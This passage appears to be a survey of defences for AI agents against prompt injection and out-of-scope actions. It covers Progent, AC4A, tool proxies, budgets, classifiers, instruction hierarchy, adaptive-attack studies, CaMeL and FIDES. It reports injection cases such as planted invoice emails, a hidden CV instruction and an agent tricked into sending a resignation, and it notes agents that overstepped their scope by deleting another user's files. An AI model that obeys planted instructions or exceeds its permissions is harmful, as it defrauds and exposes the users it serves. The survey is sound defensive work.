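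Most of the mistakes began with an incomplete request. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old files linked to a range of tickets but did not say whose. The agent tried to delete another user's files, and the checker approved. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned. Using a stronger model as the checker did not consistently help, because it also lacked that information.

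The checkers did better when the request included a sentence stating its limits. They missed 8% to 26% of out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues derived the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so ordinary users would probably do worse. Still, a clerk can add "existing suppliers only, and only to accounts on record" with very little effort.

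### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model write the rules but leave the decision on each call to ordinary software. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. A rule for the invoice assistant might be:

`allow prepare_payment when supplier == "A" and amount <= 2000`

Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message. By default, it returns a message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's original task so that the agent can continue.

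The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside content. The policy often has to change as the agent learns more. A user might ask an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, and the agent can't tell which tools it will need until it reads the email. Changing the policy based on outside content is dangerous, because an attacker can also use an email to ask for more tools.

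Progent therefore separates the drafting of a change from its acceptance. After each tool call, a model first decides whether the policy might need updating, without access to the call's result. If so, it drafts a new policy using the result. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then looks for any call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

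A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Suppose the assistant looks up supplier A's record and the model adds a condition that payments must go to the account listed there. The new policy allows fewer calls, so Progent applies it. If a fraudster's email leads the model to add supplier B, the solver finds a newly permitted payment and Progent requires approval. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

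This guarantee depends on the previous policy. If the first policy allowed payments to any account, restricting them to the fraudster's account would count as a reduction, and Progent would accept it without anyone's approval. The assistant's first policy should therefore allow payments only to accounts on record.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With Progent, the attack success rate, the share of attacked scenarios in which the attacker achieved their goal, fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents performed their legitimate tasks about as well as they did without Progent. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

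In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the model wrote good policies, but are weak evidence about the solver's check. The first policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Many of the benchmark's tasks have clearly stated goals, unlike the vague requests on which the checkers failed in Yang and colleagues' tests. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review need not take much time.

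An outside test found a similar but less complete reduction in successful attacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one template for it and describe the result as a single small data point.

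*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct policies, and hostile tool results could cause the update step to loosen those policies. The solver now detects such loosening, but this helps only if whoever reviews the change rejects it.

### AC4A

Progent's rules apply to particular tools. If an agent can reach a calendar through both an API and a web browser, each route needs its own rules. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) instead attaches permissions to the data or service being protected, so one permission covers both routes.

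A permission in AC4A combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a tree, and permission for a year includes all its months. Each application supplies a permission function, which determines the permissions sufficient for a given call, and a second function, which subtracts the permissions the agent already has from those it needs.

Suppose an agent requests calendar events from 1 January to 15 February 2026. The permission function might list those 46 days or round up to two whole months. If it rounds up and the user has granted January, AC4A subtracts January and blocks the call because February remains. It allows a call only when nothing remains. It does the subtraction separately for each action, so permission to read never counts as permission to write.

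Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with an agent that had to book a flight. The agent had permission to read the calendar for June, and AC4A blocked it from reading July or adding an event on 29 June. Permission to read flight information let it search for flights, but it needed separate permission to book one. AC4A then blocked it from reading the user's credit card details. When the agent used a browser instead, AC4A covered up the forbidden parts of each page before the agent received it.

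These were demonstrations and did not measure a success rate against attackers. Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining the mappings between applications and permissions the most significant practical limitation. If a permission function reports that a call reads only January when it also reads February, AC4A will allow too much. Its browser version also leaves any unmapped part of a page visible, which is convenient for headings and menus but goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults.

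For the invoice assistant, AC4A also cannot directly express a maximum amount, so "payments under £2,000" would have to be a separate resource from "payments". Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent that receives write permission to change one meeting can later use it to delete another on the same day. Progent is better suited to enforcing payment limits, and AC4A to protecting a supplier's record from every tool that might reach it.

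### Hiding tools from the model

A stricter approach is to keep the model from seeing forbidden tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this in May with a proxy between the agent and its MCP tool servers. The proxy reads the agent's role from its token and returns only the tools allowed for that role. It checks the role again when the agent calls a tool, in case the model invents a tool name or picks one up from an injected instruction.

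Uppala assembled 507 tools for payments, messaging, software development and other work, and wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. Some tasks contained an open request for a forbidden operation, some contained an implied request, some included a claim of special authority, and some began with a harmless step. Uppala ran three models on every task under three conditions. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorised tool.

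| Model | All tools visible, no guidance | All tools visible, with a written list of permitted ones | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

When models had no guidance, claims of authority were the most effective way to get them to choose unauthorised tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 96% of those tasks. The strongest prompt-only defence in the study was a written list of permitted tools with an instruction to use no others. It helped greatly with two of the models but failed to block more than a third of attempts with the other.

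The test required the models to choose a tool every time, so they could not refuse. In a follow-up that let them decline to call a tool, Uppala gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The requests differed from those in the main test, but the result suggests that the main test overstates how often Claude Haiku would misuse tools in practice.

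The zeros follow from the proxy's design, because a model cannot use a tool that the proxy neither shows it nor runs. For this to hold, Uppala assumes that the token issuer is trustworthy, that nobody has tampered with the tool list, and that each tool is assigned to the right role. Uppala also assumes that the agent has no other route to the tools and cannot pass work to another agent with broader permissions. The proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request for the tool list.

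The zero result also applies only to tools outside the agent's role. The invoice assistant needs its payment tool, so the proxy would show the assistant that tool, and a fraudster could still try to misuse it. Preventing that requires rules on the tool's arguments, like those in Progent.

### Confining files, processes and network access

A tool can do things that its call does not specify. Suppose the invoice assistant calls a program that converts a PDF invoice to text. The enforcement point allows the call because the tool and the filename are both permitted. But if an attacker has tampered with the converter, it might also read other invoices, start another program or send copies to an outside server. The enforcement point would not check these actions because they would not appear as tool calls.

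Sandboxing limits the running program itself. The operating system can restrict which folders the program reads and writes, which other programs it starts and which network addresses it contacts. The converter needs to read one folder and write to another. It doesn't need a network connection, so the sandbox can block all of its network access, which would stop it from sending anything out, whatever went wrong inside it.

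*AgentBound* (2025) applies such limits to MCP servers, which often have broad access to the machine they run on. Each server gets a manifest listing the permissions it needs, and AgentBound enforces it without changes to the server. The project studied the 296 most popular servers and generated manifests automatically. It sent 96 of them to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct as written. The rest needed changes, so someone should review a generated manifest before relying on it.

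Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks a browser agent's actions at the level of web requests rather than clicks. A click on "Pay" might be just a pair of screen coordinates, but the resulting request can identify the action in a form that a rule can use. Website developers have to supply information about what their sites' requests mean.

Names can also be misleading, for instance when a harmless-looking filename leads to a different file. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies the object a name refers to before making a decision. It then checks, at the moment of use, that the operation reaches that same object.

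Sandboxing does little to stop a harmful action that uses a permitted channel. The assistant must be able to reach the mail server to send confirmations, and a network rule that allows this will also let through an email containing bank details. Catching that email requires rules about the data itself, usually based on labels that record its source and sensitivity.

### When a permitted call still does harm

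Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Their example is a seller who manipulates an agent into favouring one product among several valid options. A supplier could similarly persuade the invoice assistant to pay its bill first. Every payment would be genuine and within the limit, so rules that check each call individually would not block any of them.

Restrictions can also be lost between the policy and the service that carries out the action. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The policy records this correctly, but the agent's credential grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential and would deliver any message to anyone. Either the service must receive the full restriction, or an enforcement point must apply it before the request reaches the service.

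The rules may also rest on a wrong idea of what a tool does. Surapani and colleagues distinguish malicious tool descriptions, written to steer the model towards misuse, from vague ones that leave out side effects. A description can also become outdated as the tool changes. If the PDF converter starts sending documents to an outside service but keeps the same name and arguments, every existing rule will still allow it.

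Surapani and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific version of a tool and a hash (digital fingerprint) of its description, and reviewing the policy when either changes. This would not catch a remote tool whose operator changes its behaviour but not its description or version number. AgenTRIM, a system they discuss, works out a tool's interface from its code and activity records. This is more reliable where the company can get that code and those records.

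### Forty payments of £900

Suppose the company lowers the assistant's limit to £1,000 per payment. A fraudster who has got a false supplier into the company's records sends forty invoices for £900 each. The assistant requests forty payments, totalling £36,000, and each one passes because it is under the limit.

A cumulative budget would also limit the total. If the assistant may prepare at most £5,000 of payments in a day, the first five requests bring the total to £4,500. The sixth would bring it to £5,400, so the enforcement point denies it and the remaining thirty-four. This reduces the possible loss from £36,000 to £4,500.

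The budget should belong to the clerk or the company account and cover a fixed period. If it belonged to a session, a fraudster could get a fresh £5,000 whenever the assistant restarted. The amount is harder to set, because if genuine invoices come to £12,000 on a busy day, a £5,000 budget would block genuine payments, while a £15,000 budget would allow sixteen fraudulent ones. A separate, lower budget for new suppliers would limit this fraud and disrupt ordinary work less.

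The enforcement point also has to keep an accurate count when requests arrive together, so Zhou and Zhang recommend checking the remaining budget and reserving the amount in one indivisible step. If a £900 payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, so the £900 should stay reserved until the payment system confirms whether it did. Any retry should carry the original request's identifier so that the payment system can recognise a duplicate. This is less reliable with agents than with ordinary software, because the model might respond to the timeout by requesting two £450 payments under new identifiers.

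Sub-agents need to share their parent agent's budget. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software library that subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. If a parent with £5,000 gives a sub-agent £2,000, it keeps £3,000, so together they can still spend only £5,000. An early version accepted negative allowances, so giving a sub-agent minus £1,000 would have raised the parent's budget to £6,000. The developers fixed this in the next version.

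A budget limits total spending, whether or not the payments are genuine. If the false invoices arrive first, they use up £4,500 of the day's £5,000, and the enforcement point then rejects payments to honest suppliers.

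## Validating what the agent reads

A budget limits the loss from false invoices only after they have reached the assistant, but an organisation can also check text before the assistant reads it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends validating every input to an agent and filtering for prompt injection, though it expects these controls only to "partially mitigate" the common risks.

Permission to read a mailbox does not determine how far an agent should trust its contents. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent needs authority to read an inbox, which also contains text from strangers. In their design, the enforcement point checks both the agent's authority and whether the content that prompted an action was allowed to prompt it.

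Structural checks test a message's form and origin, such as whether a field has the right type and format, whether a number is in range, and whether the sender is on a list. Ordinary software can do this exactly. Checks on meaning test whether a text contains instructions the agent should ignore. They can only estimate this, because the same sentence can be an attack in one message and a useful instruction in another.

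A structural check can also leave an attacker no room to write instructions. If the software that reads invoices passes on only an eight-digit order number and an amount between £0 and £2,000, neither field can hold a sentence. This doesn't work when the task needs free text, such as a supplier's explanation of why a delivery was short.

### An email with new bank details

The email that led to the refused payment at 09:08 gave new bank details for supplier B. It might be genuine, or it might come from a fraudster who used a lookalike address or broke into the supplier's real mailbox.

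| Check | Genuine email | Lookalike address | Supplier's mailbox, taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort code has six digits and account number has eight | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sender's address is on the supplier's record | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Account matches the supplier's record | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Classifier finds no planted instructions | Probably pass | Probably pass | Probably pass |

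The sender check catches the lookalike address, provided the mail system also rejects forged addresses. The account check stops all three emails, including the genuine one, because any change of bank produces a mismatch. None of the checks can distinguish the genuine email from the one sent from the hijacked mailbox, so someone has to phone the supplier on a number the company already had. Software can enforce this by refusing to change bank details until an employee has recorded the call.

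The classifier will probably pass all three because the email may contain no instructions to the agent. A notice that a supplier has changed banks is ordinary business correspondence, and a fraudulent one differs only in being false. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real attacks now resemble the deception that fraudsters use on people. For products that screen an agent's inputs, spotting these attacks becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", often without the necessary context.

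A fraudster may also add text meant to make the model skip a check or use a different tool. Defences that check the meaning of the input are designed to catch this text.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the database a command with a placeholder in it and sending the user's input separately. If someone types a command into a form that asks for a supplier's name, the database looks for a supplier with that name instead of running the command.

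A developer can write a prompt template that asks a model to summarise an email and leaves a gap for the email's text. Software fills the gap before the model receives the prompt, and the model processes the request and the email as one sequence of tokens. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant can hide text in a CV that leads the model to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data, screen it for attacks, or train the model to prefer the recruiter's instructions. David C argues that these defences all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

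SQL injection became known in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches passed before better defaults made them rare. David C warns that prompt injection could cause a similar wave of attacks as companies build language models into most of their software.

Christodorescu and colleagues suggest a closer comparison with programs that load new code while they run. Web browsers do this constantly, since most pages load scripts from other sites. This is manageable because the browser can identify the address each script came from and restrict what the script can access. Agents also pick up instructions as they work, but the source of each instruction is much harder to establish.

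OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, two weeks after David C's post, reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's browser agent. It described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like online scams, and said that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult, though OpenAI expected to keep lowering the risk. Both posts leave open the possibility of a model that resists nearly every attack, but they rule out a guarantee that it will resist the next one.

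### Marking untrusted text

Of the defences that address what a text means, the easiest to add is marking the text that the model should distrust. Spotlighting, a 2024 method, puts markers around untrusted text, such as an email, before adding it to the context. The developer instructs the model in the system prompt to treat anything inside the markers as data. Prompt sandwiching instead repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. Neither method requires retraining the model, but both depend on the model complying.

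Researchers have also tried building the marking into the model by adding a learned signal to each token that identifies its source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that this mainly changed how readily a model refused, and did less to improve how accurately it resolved conflicts between instructions.

### Screening with a classifier

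A classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an attack. Many are small language models trained on both known attacks and harmless text. A classifier is more flexible than searching for forbidden phrases, which David C advises against because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

Once a system has flagged a suspicious document, it can block it, hold it for a person to review, or let it through with a warning. Anthropic chose the last option for Claude Code's automatic mode. A classifier scans files, web pages and other tool results before they enter the agent's context. If one looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the classifier adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. A false alarm does little harm, because the agent can still use the document. But the agent still reads any real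 attack, so the protection depends on whether it heeds the warning.

### Ranking instructions by source

Model developers can also train a model to prioritise some sources over others. Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and tested it on GPT-3.5. OpenAI currently ranks messages, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and tool. System messages contain OpenAI's own rules, developer messages come from whoever built the application, and tool messages hold whatever a tool returns, including the text of emails. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that a developer has told not to give away answers. The tutor should still withhold them when a student asks.

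Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Each source's instructions define a set of acceptable responses, Cᵢ. The model starts with all possible responses, B₀, and goes through the sources from the most trusted to the least:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response remains, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

For example, suppose the developer of the invoice assistant allows payments only to accounts on record, and the clerk asks it to pay the morning's invoices. The assistant can follow both instructions. If it then reads an email demanding payment to a new account, it should ignore the demand, because paying that account would break the developer's rule.

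Taken literally, the rule has a gap. If an email contains a request to send copies of all payment confirmations to another address, and nobody has forbidden this, the request conflicts with nothing and the model may carry it out. Developers can narrow the gap by stating limits in advance, which also helped the permission checkers that Yang and colleagues tested.

### A thousand false alarms

Attacks are rare among the documents a company receives, so even an accurate classifier is hard to use. If 10 of 100,000 documents are malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents will flag about 1,000 clean documents along with about 10 malicious ones.

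true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9

The filter raises about 1,000 false alarms for 10 true ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, a reviewer will spend about 34 hours finding 10 attacks, and will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. For half the alarms to be real, the filter would have to flag only about one clean document in 10,000. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the filter would miss more attacks.

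Automatically blocking every flagged document saves the 34 hours but loses 1,000 honest documents, some of them invoices that suppliers expect the company to pay. A better option is to combine the filter with a structural check. If only 20 of the flagged documents would lead to a payment or a change to a supplier's record, a person can review them. The assistant can read the rest with its payment tool switched off.

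The 99% figure also overstates how well the filter protects against repeated attacks, because it describes one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a fraudster who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter. Real attackers can do better by learning from their failures.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers have usually tested defences against fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defence. Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model, four are classifiers, and two rely on a test hidden from the attacker. The original evaluations found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Under adaptive attack, the rate rose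 above 90% for most of them.

The table shows results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard attack is a fixed template included in the benchmark. The adaptive column gives the share of attacked scenarios in which an automated attacker succeeded at least once in up to 800 tries.

| Defence | Type | Ordinary tasks completed | Standard attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
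|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marking | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeated request | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden test | 58% | 0% | 89% |

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool calls. Like PIGuard, it stopped every standard attack, so a company that tested only with those would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. Training a model to resist injected instructions worked no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, rose from 2% to 96%.

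The column for ordinary tasks shows how much false alarms reduce the work an agent completes. PIGuard protected best against attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as with no defence. Protect AI's classifier reduced task completion just as much and gave less protection.

A stronger model, GPT-5 Mini, made some difference. With no added defence, the standard attack never succeeded against it, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues expected that an attacker with a larger budget would overcome these defences too. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario.

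The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests had large computing budgets and could learn from each failed attempt. A fraudster who emails an invoice assistant usually learns only whether the money arrives, so the tests' success rates are too pessimistic as a forecast for one company. But they show that the defences cannot guarantee protection. PIGuard also slowed the attacker down, raising the median number of tries from 13 to 46 among scenarios that the attacker eventually broke. That delay is useful if someone is watching for failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers a useful but limited layer, mainly against unsophisticated attacks.

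The study left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside text, because these designs would inherently have blocked most of the selected attacks. Such designs suit a narrower range of tasks.

### How defenders have responded

Nasr and colleagues argued that training against a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, and that the attacks need to improve during training. OpenAI's IH-Challenge project, on which Nasr also worked, trained a version of GPT-5 Mini this way to rank instructions:

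1. The researchers prepared simple tasks with a trusted rule that a short program can check, such as answering only "yes" or "no".
2. An attacking model wrote a less trusted message meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule. It tried drafts on the current version of the model and revised them.
3. GPT-5 Mini answered the final message several times. The program scored each answer, and training reinforced the ones that kept to the rule.

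Because a model can score well by refusing everything, the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as failure. Without these requests, the model's helpfulness score on a separate safety test fell from 77% to 61%.

They then hired 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts as they went, usually for a bounty of $510 per target. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% with the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one. When a second copy of the model checked its answers, the success rate fell to 7.1%. This is a substantial improvement under the kind of test Nasr and colleagues had asked for. However, the tasks involved rules about what the model may write, so the results are a poor guide to how well an agent with a mailbox and a payment tool would resist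 attacks.

After training, GPT-5 Mini resisted 100% of the prompt injections in OpenAI's own fixed set of attacks on agents, up from 44%. A perfect score on a fixed set is weaker evidence, for the reasons Nasr and colleagues gave. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished version, and the attacker's success rate climbed steadily, though more slowly when the second copy was checking answers. The training slightly reduced the quality of answers to ordinary requests. GPT-5 Mini gave a better answer than an older OpenAI model 71% of the time before training and 66% after.

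Tests of ranking have also been somewhat artificial. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, an earlier test that covers tool outputs, gives the model ready-made tool calls and results instead of letting it choose its own calls in a working system. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still describes ranking as brittle, but the evaluations it cites are from 2024 and 2025, before Guo and colleagues' training.

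OpenAI routinely trains its Atlas browser agent this way. An attacking model searches for new injections, and OpenAI trains the agent against the ones that work. In one case, the agent was meant to write an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation instead. OpenAI used such findings to train a new version, which it released to all Atlas users. It also advises users against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for planted instructions to influence the agent. A clerk using the invoice assistant would do better to name the suppliers and the batch of invoices.

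By March, OpenAI was putting more weight on limiting what a manipulated agent can do. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so it limits how much the worker can refund.

Later models are much harder to attack than the December 2025 posts might suggest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios when additional software screened its inputs and blocked dangerous actions. Without that software, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger successfully attacked Opus 5 in Claude Code's automatic mode in at least three of every five runs. An earlier evaluation commissioned by Anthropic ran 72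 scenarios ten times each and found no successful attacks in that mode, but it did not include Rehberger's attack.

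## Controlling where data may go

Even if some planted instructions will always get through, an organisation can limit what they affect once the agent has read them. Information-flow control labels data to control where it may go and what it may influence. Ordinary software tracks the labels as the agent works and checks them before each tool call, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether the model recognised an attack. Denning published the mathematical basis for this method in 1976.

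### Two labels on every value

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label marks the value as trusted, or as untrusted if an outsider could have written it. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. When a program or a model combines values, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything derived from an untrusted value is untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result:

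readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the invoice assistant has read supplier A's price list, which only the company and supplier A may read, and an order from supplier B, which only the company and supplier B may read. Only the company may then read any text based on both documents, so the assistant may not email that text to supplier B. Checks on individual tool calls would not detect that such an email violates the restriction on supplier A's price list.

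Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. A tool call with real consequences, such as preparing a payment, goes ahead only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. A tool call that sends data out goes ahead only if every recipient is a permitted reader. The second rule limits what a message can reveal, though a planted instruction could still trigger the message.

The labels for the 09:08 email about supplier B's new bank account would be as follows:

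| Value | Source | Integrity | May the clerk see it? | May it become the payee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account number in the email | Email | Untrusted | Yes | No |
| The same number, copied by the model into a note headed "verified details" | Email, through the model | Untrusted | Yes | No |
| Account number on file | Supplier records | Trusted | Yes | Yes |

The number keeps its label when it is copied. The assistant can use it as the payee only after an employee has confirmed the change with the supplier and updated the record. The assistant then takes the number from the record.

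Applied strictly, though, these rules would stop the assistant from paying anyone. It uses an order number from an email to find the supplier's record, so the record it retrieves also depends on untrusted data. The company therefore needs an exception. Zhou and Zhang use the established terms endorsement, for a rule that lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification, for a rule that releases restricted data. The company could let an emailed order number select an open order, provided the payee's account comes from the company's own records. The most a fraudster could then do is trigger payment of a real order to the real supplier.

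### CaMeL: plan first, read later

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits an agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answers by name without reading them, for instance to display a summary.

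Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in this pattern. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so text planted there could lead it to return an attacker's address instead. The agent would then send the document to the attacker while still following the correct plan.

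Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, which adds data tracking to the two models. Suppose the clerk asks the invoice assistant to pay the latest invoice if it matches an open order.

1. The privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions. Before anything reads the email, it writes a program in a restricted version of the Python language:

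```
invoice = get_latest_invoice()
number = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order number", invoice)
order = find_open_order(number)
if order:
    prepare_payment(order.supplier_account, order.amount)
```

2. A custom interpreter runs the program one line at a time. It stores the email with tags that record its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, a looser use of the word than Hardy's.
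3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the order number in a specified format.
4. The interpreter records which values each new value came from. It therefore keeps track of the fact that the order number came from the email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy. The policy for payments might accept an account number from the supplier records and block one from an email, or ask the clerk about it.

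If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the privileged model never reads that instruction, and the program has no line that forwards mail. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can decide which of the program's existing branches runs, such as whether there is an order to pay, but it cannot add a new branch.

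The privileged model has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any of it, so developers must describe the exact format of that output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time job. Writing and maintaining the policies takes ongoing work, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is wary of any design that asks ordinary users to do it.

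### FIDES: hide first, decide step by step

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to keep the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time and can change its plan. It controls what the model reads along the way.

1. The context starts out trusted, because it contains only the developer's instructions and the clerk's request.
2. When a tool returns a value with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the value in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model might see the date of an email but not its body.
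3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. FIDES fills in the contents, with their labels, when it makes the call. A rule can therefore demand a trusted recipient for a message while allowing an untrusted body.
4. If the model needs a fact from the hidden text, it can put a question to a separate model that has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in another variable.
5. The model can also open a variable and read it. The context then takes on the stricter label, and the policy may block later actions because of it.

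Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with the policy and blocks any call that breaks it.

FIDES can also require an answer in a fixed format and include the format in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, a choice from eight options carries three, and an eight-digit order number carries about 27, while free text has no such limit. A company might let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence a later action, because one bit is too little to contain an instruction.

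Zhou and Zhang point out that one bit can still be decisive. In their example, the bit indicates whether a draft is approved for external release, and a "yes" from the wrong source discloses confidential data. The invoice assistant can safely check whether a supplier's email mentions an order number, but it should not use the same email to determine whether the finance director has approved the payment.

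### Tasks completed with and without the defences

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark, and Costa and colleagues used it to test FIDES. Progent and some of the twelve defences in Nasr and colleagues' study were also tested on it. *AgentDojo* (2024) consists of simulated applications with data and working tools. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as adding an event to a calendar, and a few dozen attacker goals, such as obtaining the user's credit card details. It pairs each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 or 949 attack scenarios, depending on the version. After each run, software checks the state of the applications to determine whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

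*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites published figures showing that CaMeL with GPT-4o completed 53.6% of the ordinary tasks and no attack succeeded. The researchers could not fully reproduce these figures. In their own tests, GPT-4o without a defence completed 83.0% of the tasks. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

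*SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL and got a worse result. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which keeps the step-by-step loop, completed 59 but let a small number of attacks through. The adaptation may partly explain CaMeL's low completion rate.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and a basic agent with GPT-4o, each with and without policy checks. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

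| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

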